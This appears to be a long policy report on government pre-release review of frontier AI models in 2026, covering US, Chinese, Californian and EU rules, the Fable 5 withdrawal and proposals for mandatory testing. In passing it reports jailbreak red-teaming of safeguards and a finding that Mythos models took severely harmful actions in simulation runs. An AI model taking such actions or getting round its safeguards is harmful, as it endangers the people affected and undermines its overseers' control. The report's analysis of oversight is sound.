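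In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for the law. They argue that early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. By that standard, the July incidents are a worse failure than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the law did not bring the state the most important new evidence of the year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up the organisations that can test models.

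California has begun to act on both problems. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that go much further (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, so their adoption will depend on a new governor and the legislature.

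### China: a filing that works as approval

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to file certain services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The rule applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Officials call the step a filing, but companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, after getting approval.

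The company tests the model first. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to the leaking of trade secrets, and requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate list of questions it should answer, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

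The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data and a list of blocked keywords. Officials there run their own tests before the national office decides. The Measures set no fixed period for this. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials put batches of questions to each model. It quoted an employee of one company that had failed at first without a clear explanation. The company asked its competitors what to change, adjusted the model and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

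By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Services built on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration. By comparison, CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026. The difference suggests that a government can review many AI models before release if companies do most of the testing in a standard format, as drug companies do for the FDA.

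Chinese reviewers mostly look for forbidden speech. Checking whether a chatbot refuses political questions is much quicker than testing whether it can break into a company network over 32 steps. The filing requirement also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. China's experience is therefore good evidence that officials can make companies change their models before launch, but weak evidence about how long a review of dangerous abilities would take.

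### How often Europe gets models late

Companies often warn that regulation will keep new models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, tested this on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

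Delays were small for the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on a common index of AI ability. The EU waited once, when Anthropic took 71 days to bring the Claude 3 Opus web app there, but European developers could build products on the model from the first day.

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. It probably counted models twice if they were delayed or withheld in both markets, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 add up to about 68. It attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. These attributions are tentative because GovAI relied on public sources, and companies do not always explain their decisions. A company may also blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was not ready.

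The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Image, audio and live video features faced more difficulty than text. Britain's data protection rules are broadly similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to AI. Data protection law sets no waiting period for new models, but companies delayed releases because they were unsure what the law allowed or feared enforcement. Such delays can last for months without anyone using the time to test the model.

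GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. This is to be expected, because the Act lets companies release a model as soon as they file. The study was also an easy test for the Act, because the rules for general-purpose models applied only during the study's last ten months and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers in future, according to the news service MLex (Figueiredo, 2026).

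Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. By then the most sensitive models, such as Claude Mythos, were available only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to pull Mythos and the more widely available Claude Fable. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe.

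## The United States' thirty-day review window for AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release and disclaims any power to license them. Ten days later his administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. By the end of June OpenAI had also held back a launch at the government's request.

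### What the order provides

In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave officials until 1 August to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, along with a voluntary framework for developers willing to share models early. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order sets no qualifying score, so a developer that wants to know whether its model qualifies has to ask.

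If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together to help protect critical infrastructure. Under the text, the window ends when these partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the thirty days before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. A full window would open on 1 September, so officials would have the model two months before the public and the utilities would have it one month before.

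Under the framework, the government can expect at most thirty days to review a model, and a developer that offers two days, or none, breaks no rule. Merger law, by contrast, normally requires companies to wait at least thirty days.

Only hacking ability counts towards the label. A model that was poor at cyberattacks but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify under the order, although CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new funding and does not settle who will do much of the technical work.

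Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this promise not to license models applies only to that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department kept its authority over exports. A company could not sue to enforce the promise, because the order creates no rights against the government.

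### How ninety days became thirty

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published that draft, which offered the government up to 90 days and contained the same clause on licensing. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

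Trump called off the signing of the executive order hours beforehand, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser on technology, had argued to him that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. One person familiar with the talks said only "doomers" wanted the order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

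WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order, helped by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told officials they could not put off a policy forever while models grew more powerful. Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry would accept thirty days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the shorter window the industry's latest victory.

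In these accounts, the thirty-day window was a compromise between ninety days and fourteen, and nobody cites an estimate of how long the tests take.

### Fable 5 on the market for three days

Anthropic released one new model in two versions on 9 June, before the government had a framework. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to the partners in Project Glasswing.

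In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. They were looking especially for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. Neither they nor the outsiders who spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty programme found one. But Anthropic wrote on launch day that AISI had made progress towards one in a "brief initial testing window". Anthropic did not say which American agency took part or how many hours it spent.

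Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, found that they could get Fable to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and acted on it on Friday 12 June.

Officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that barred any foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

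Each side blames the other for how it ended. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letter most likely rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department often sends such letters about selling chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. A ban covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

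### Whether the fault justified the withdrawal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models and all eight completed it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached the same one after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

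The government has defended the decision without publishing its evidence. Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Officials may know of dangers they cannot disclose, but on the public evidence, Amazon had found only a small gap in the safeguards.

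Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because it suggests that the safeguards were already good when officials forced the model off the market.

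*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Eighteen days had passed since the letter, enough time to study the report, train the classifier and have CAISI test it. The same repair would have fitted within a thirty-day window only if somebody had found the gap in the first twelve days.

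Nobody has reported that a government tester found Amazon's technique before launch. A waiting period would therefore have helped only if it had brought in testers like Amazon's, or if officials had thought of the same technique.

The dispute also showed that officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily attackers could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if weaker models can do the same work. A shared scale would not have settled what the government knew on 12 June, but it would have given both sides a common measure of severity.

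### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

Next, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

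On 26 June OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that customers needed government clearance (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), uses softer wording, stating that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default because the delay kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June.

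CAISI continued testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given a "green light". A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted". GPT-5.6 became broadly available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

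Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not describe any. They could have been new safeguards or new conditions on who got access. Altman supported government testing as long as it is "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

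The 13-day preview gave defenders only a slight head start, compared with about nine weeks for the first partners in Project Glasswing. Any benefit from the preview probably came from CAISI's tests and any changes OpenAI made in response.

### A framework that companies read but could not keep

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the government finished the voluntary framework on schedule at the start of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cites an official who confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details. On 4 August White House staff went through the document with selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported a month later that the participants were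 essentially working from memory.

Most public information about the framework comes from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state of the art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. One participant said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. It is unclear how this fits with the NSA director's classified threshold.

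The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, which gives testers a more finished model but less time. During the review, access would be limited, with high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. These precautions address a Congressional Research Service warning that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

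Smaller developers have the hardest choice because they must decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they have not seen, and some may not be eligible. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) worry that officials are quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, CBS News reported, and nothing in the order requires it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

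### The NSA, and who tests first

The order puts the NSA in charge of the label, and the agency also has a key role in testing. In August, its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An intelligence agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks but rarely explains itself in public. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it.

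Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Those reports had been one of the few ways for outsiders to judge the quality of government testing.

The order also affects Britain, because the American government gets a model before "other trusted partners". AISI would have to wait for access, if it counts as a partner at all. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 but kept the later Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* did not explain why Anthropic treated the newer model differently.

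Outside testers could have checked Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. As with the earlier pair, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users and sold the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.1 to everyone.

| Model | Outside testing before release | Length of US review | Restriction at government request or order | Change reported |
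|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | US government, AISI and private testers | "Weeks", hours not stated | Both withdrawn after three days; controls lasted 18 days | New classifier, after release |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | CAISI and private testers | Start not stated; 13 days of preview | About 20 approved customers until 9 July | "Many changes", none described |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI and others | Not stated | None reported | Monitoring of tool use, based on OpenAI's internal experience |
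| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not AISI for Mythos 5.1 | Not stated | None reported; Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users | Not stated |

Since August, the public record of government review has become less detailed, although models have become more capable. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, yet the public knows less about the American review of Astra than about the review of GPT-5.6.

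### Licensing without rules

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. It says the administration now sets the standards for new models, decides who gets early access and chooses when they can be released to the public, all without authority from Congress. The think tank opposes much of what Trump does, but it grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

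The strongest evidence for this view comes from government officials. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. A week later the White House denied that anybody grants approval. Yet OpenAI waited for permission that it supposedly did not need. It had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But after Anthropic lost its best product overnight, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

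Arms sales work in a similar way. Presidents respected informal holds from Congress when ignoring them would have harmful consequences, and otherwise went ahead. Here the export controls created those consequences. The order's thirty days mattered little by comparison, since nobody was keeping track of them in June and July.

In practice OpenAI faced something close to an approval regime, but without the usual protections. It had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for deciding. An American chemical company knows the five findings the EPA can make, and a drug company that the FDA turns down gets a letter listing the faults. Even China's filing system, which also has no deadline, has a public standard.

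Without rules, favouritism is easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model, or delaying one company's release while a competitor that the president's family had invested in went ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Its more concrete concern is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

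Sacks denied that the quarrel had anything to do with the controls. His denial has some support, because the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Those abilities would explain why officials scrutinized both companies, but not why a narrow jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown.

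The clearest argument on the other side is that the two interventions were emergency measures, taken before the framework existed. Companies could now plan for a known window, as Altman expects. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. If reviews become routine, the events of June 2026 may look like an improvised start. But outsiders cannot confirm that reviews have become routine while the framework stays secret, and the government still has the export power that gave its requests force.

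### Voluntary where it matters most

The Congressional Research Service found that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The August framework appears to have made the definition problem worse by leaving out open models. Open releases are the hardest to reverse, while the closed releases that the review still covers are the easiest, as Anthropic's shutdown showed.

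The White House's practical reason for the exemption is that a voluntary American review would not bind Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, and could put American developers at a disadvantage. This concern about competition is reasonable, but exempting open models does not make them any safer.

A review tied to release would also have begun too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in in July. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, although officials finished it weeks after the breach.

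These gaps are consistent with the licensing argument, because the same arrangement can be nearly compulsory for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have valuable products that the government can reach, but matter very little to a company that publishes its model for download.

### What the five tests can show

Nobody can say whether developers file when they should, because filing is voluntary and the threshold is secret. Outsiders do not know which models were covered or which companies agreed to take part.

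Qualified people at CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, with OpenAI's engineers on hand to help. The public does not know how many people did the work, how long they had with each model before launch, or what access they had. For later models, the public does not even know which American agency did the testing.

The biggest unknown is whether officials found anything that the companies had missed. The only fault with a public history came from Amazon. Altman's mention of "many changes" suggests that officials also raised points about GPT-5.6, but a company can make changes that satisfy an official without fixing a danger. CAISI could answer much of this by publishing a short account of each fault once the developer has fixed it, as software companies routinely do with security flaws, but its publications are reportedly paused.

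The American process changed the companies' plans. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days and rebuilt a safeguard, and OpenAI delayed its launch by 13 days. That was more change in one summer than two years of voluntary agreements had publicly shown. The changes came from pressure and export law, and the review window was not yet in use.

There is no good evidence that anyone was safer as a result. For Fable, the benefit was probably small because eight other models could perform the same exploit. The harm to customers is clearer. They lost access to a model they were paying for, and its stricter classifier now interrupts more legitimate work. For GPT-5.6, the benefit could have been large or zero, depending on changes that neither OpenAI nor the government has described.

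## Proposals for a mandatory review before release

OpenAI proposed a compulsory review of new models about three weeks before officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Anthropic proposed a stricter plan eight days after OpenAI did, and members of Congress have been drafting bills since June. The plans would replace the improvised permission process used that summer with a law. They differ mainly in what happens when the government finds a problem or runs out of time.

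| Proposal, 2026 | Wait | Who tests | If the tester is late | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | A legal deadline of unstated length | CAISI | Company may release without penalty | None |
| Anthropic's framework, as Amodei described it in June | No length given | A government agency or licensed private testers | No rule given | Government can block or reverse a release |
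| FRONTIER Act, July | None before release | Licensed private auditors | Release does not depend on them | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Third Way's memo, August | No length given | CAISI or licensed private auditors | No rule given | A model that fails stays off the market |
| Amodei's plan, November | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Government agencies, licensed testers or both | An agency can lengthen the wait | Government can block release, training and internal use |

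### A deadline or a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reprints with comments, CAISI would test the most capable models, check their safeguards and recommend fixes. The company would still decide whether to release, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. If CAISI then missed its deadline because it was short of either, the company could go ahead with the release.

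Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could release a model if CAISI missed its review deadline, and CAISI would have no power to block a release. If CAISI found a serious danger in the first week, the company could still launch, at the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. By contrast, even the old chemicals law let the EPA restrict or ban a substance during its 90-day review. The Institute's analyst, Fatima Faisal Khan, thinks the threat of bad publicity and lawsuits would work for most of what OpenAI proposes but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan also notes that the rule would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension after a missed deadline instead of automatic permission.

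OpenAI's design does have an advantage, because an office that can refuse a release can also use that power against a company it dislikes. In June, Anthropic's defenders suspected that this had happened.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. Amodei says the law would have to guard against favouritism, but he does not say how.

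The November plan would also let the government block training runs and internal use, through a set administrative process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

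Writing for Third Way, Sexton argues that the government already has a veto, because it used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. A law would add requirements for evidence, equal treatment and a published procedure. Sexton wants refusals to be temporary and reversible, and wants the defenders of critical infrastructure to get each model first. But if CAISI had the final say, it would still be part of the Commerce Department, where a White House could pressure it. Licensed private auditors would be less exposed to political pressure, but the AI companies would pay them.

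Penalties are the vaguest part of these plans. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" and no blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm, but names no fine and no standard of care. Sexton's memo has no fine for releasing a model without a review either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei would leave ordinary liability in place, so a company that followed the new rules could still lose a lawsuit if it had been careless. The size of a fine may matter less than the power to block a release. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the sales a leading company could make by launching a few weeks early.

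### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would suspend state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its present budget.

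On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act. A private auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even one still in development. This power would cover the internal stage, which the voluntary thirty-day window misses. But as Sexton notes, neither text requires anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. A company could release on its planned date while its auditor was still working, so the FRONTIER Act would not create a waiting period.

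In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that give the federal government a role in testing, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Since the midterm elections, Democrats have been preparing bills that would require independent tests of advanced models, and they could introduce them once they take over Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

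The states' role may be the hardest thing to settle. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state laws on frontier safety, while Amodei wants it to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Khan worries that Congress can cancel California's law in a day, but CAISI would need years to build the tests and the network of auditors meant to replace it. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had no final definition of the incidents companies must report. One safeguard would be to keep the state laws in force until the federal review is running.

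### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones to improve future frontier models. The wait would not delay sales, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. The aim is to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. AI companies already use their models for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between that and a fully automated loop.

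A wait before sale keeps a dangerous tool away from customers but does little to slow the company's research, because its researchers can use the new model from the first day. A wait before internal use does slow the research. Under Amodei's wording, a company could sell a model while its own researchers were still barred from using it to develop the next one.

The internal wait is much harder to enforce, however, because only insiders know which models a company's researchers are using, whereas anyone can see a public launch. Amodei therefore also wants outside evaluators placed in each company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

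annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a way to police the clock. A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using one internally, it would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. The clock would start then, and the developer could only run safety tests on that checkpoint until it ran out. Waits would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The auditor could let the company use a named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if a patched model were needed to counter one already doing damage. Training could continue throughout. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testers.

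A mandatory wait before a company can use a new model internally delays its research more when the new model is a bigger improvement. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, the company's researchers do 60 days of work with the old model when they could have done 72 with the new one. Making up the missing 12 days of work takes 10 days at the new pace, so over ten generations the company falls about 100 days behind. If each model instead doubled the pace, the same wait would cause a 30-day delay per generation. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up its research most, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

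The AI Futures Project has run the proposal through its simulation of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach certain milestones with and without a given policy. The results span a wide range, and the project uses the middle one.

| Wait before use in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
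| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The upper row assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The lower row matters because Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The company waits after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Gould and Bostock, using the same project's model, estimated that 14 days would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The project describes the uncertainty in these forecasts as high. In all the estimates, though, a short wait adds weeks or months, far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

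Anthropic's other measure was a one-time delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Lifland reports that in the simulation this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the project thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

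The 42-day pause delays dangerous capabilities by an estimated three days because only the training run stopped. Researchers kept finding better methods, so the delayed model will probably be better than the November one would have been. A 14-day wait adds a longer delay because it applies to every new model. The estimate doesn't measure whether the six weeks improved Anthropic's security, which was the company's stated purpose. Outsiders could judge that only from what Anthropic fixed.

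### How many testers a deadline needs

If the law lets a company go ahead with a release when the reviewers are late, whether the review provides real scrutiny depends largely on the number of reviewers. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of CAISI's workload.

Suppose five frontier companies each release four models a year, or 20 in total. OpenAI had released at least three by September 2026. Suppose also that each of Amodei's four dangers takes five testers four weeks to test for, or 80 tester-weeks in all, and that setting up access and testing the fixes takes another 20. Each release then needs 100 tester-weeks, and the year's releases need 2,000. If each tester spends 40 weeks a year on reviews and the rest on leave, training and developing new tests, 50 testers would be enough, provided releases arrived evenly.

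They don't arrive evenly. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 came 17 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. With a thirty-day deadline, the testers must have time in that particular month, and spare weeks in a quiet month are wasted. Thirty testers can finish one review a month and sixty can finish two. If releases come at random, this is roughly what would happen in an average year:

| Testers | Cost at $500,000 each | Reviews they could do in a year | Releases they fail to finish in time, out of 20 |
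|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $15 million | 12 | About 10 |
| 60 | $30 million | 24 | About 4 |
| 90 | $45 million | 36 | 1 or 2 |
| 120 | $60 million | 48 | Fewer than 1 |

The cost per tester includes pay, computing and secure facilities, so the testers in the top row would use up CAISI's whole current budget, and half of all new models would still go out under deemed clearance. The sixty testers in the second row could handle more releases than the companies make in a year, but about one in five would still miss a full review because several would arrive at once.

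Khan's limited extension would help the office with 60 testers, because they could catch up in the quiet months. It would do little for an office of 30, because companies would submit eight more models a year than that office could review. Lawmakers would then have to choose between a growing queue, like the EPA's, and automatic permission a month later.

The result depends on how much work each model takes and how many versions need review. If testing took 200 tester-weeks per model because the models were harder to measure, 60 testers would do no better than 30 do in the table. If each company also had to submit eight internal versions a year, the number of yearly reviews would rise from 20 to 60, and even 90 testers could not keep up. OpenAI would limit the load by setting thresholds for when an updated version needs a new review. That would help a lot if most updates were small, but a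 company could also present a large change as a small one.

Congress could afford the staff. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI would pay for 200 testers at $500,000 each, or 100 at $1 million each. Khan expects experts to be scarcer than computing power, because AI companies compete for the same few people and running tests takes little computing compared with training. Testers hired from those companies may have a conflict of interest if they used to work for the company under review or hope to work there next. Because there are about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government staff could do the testing themselves faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

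### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei has also argued for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, delay will cause deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the people who died because of it.

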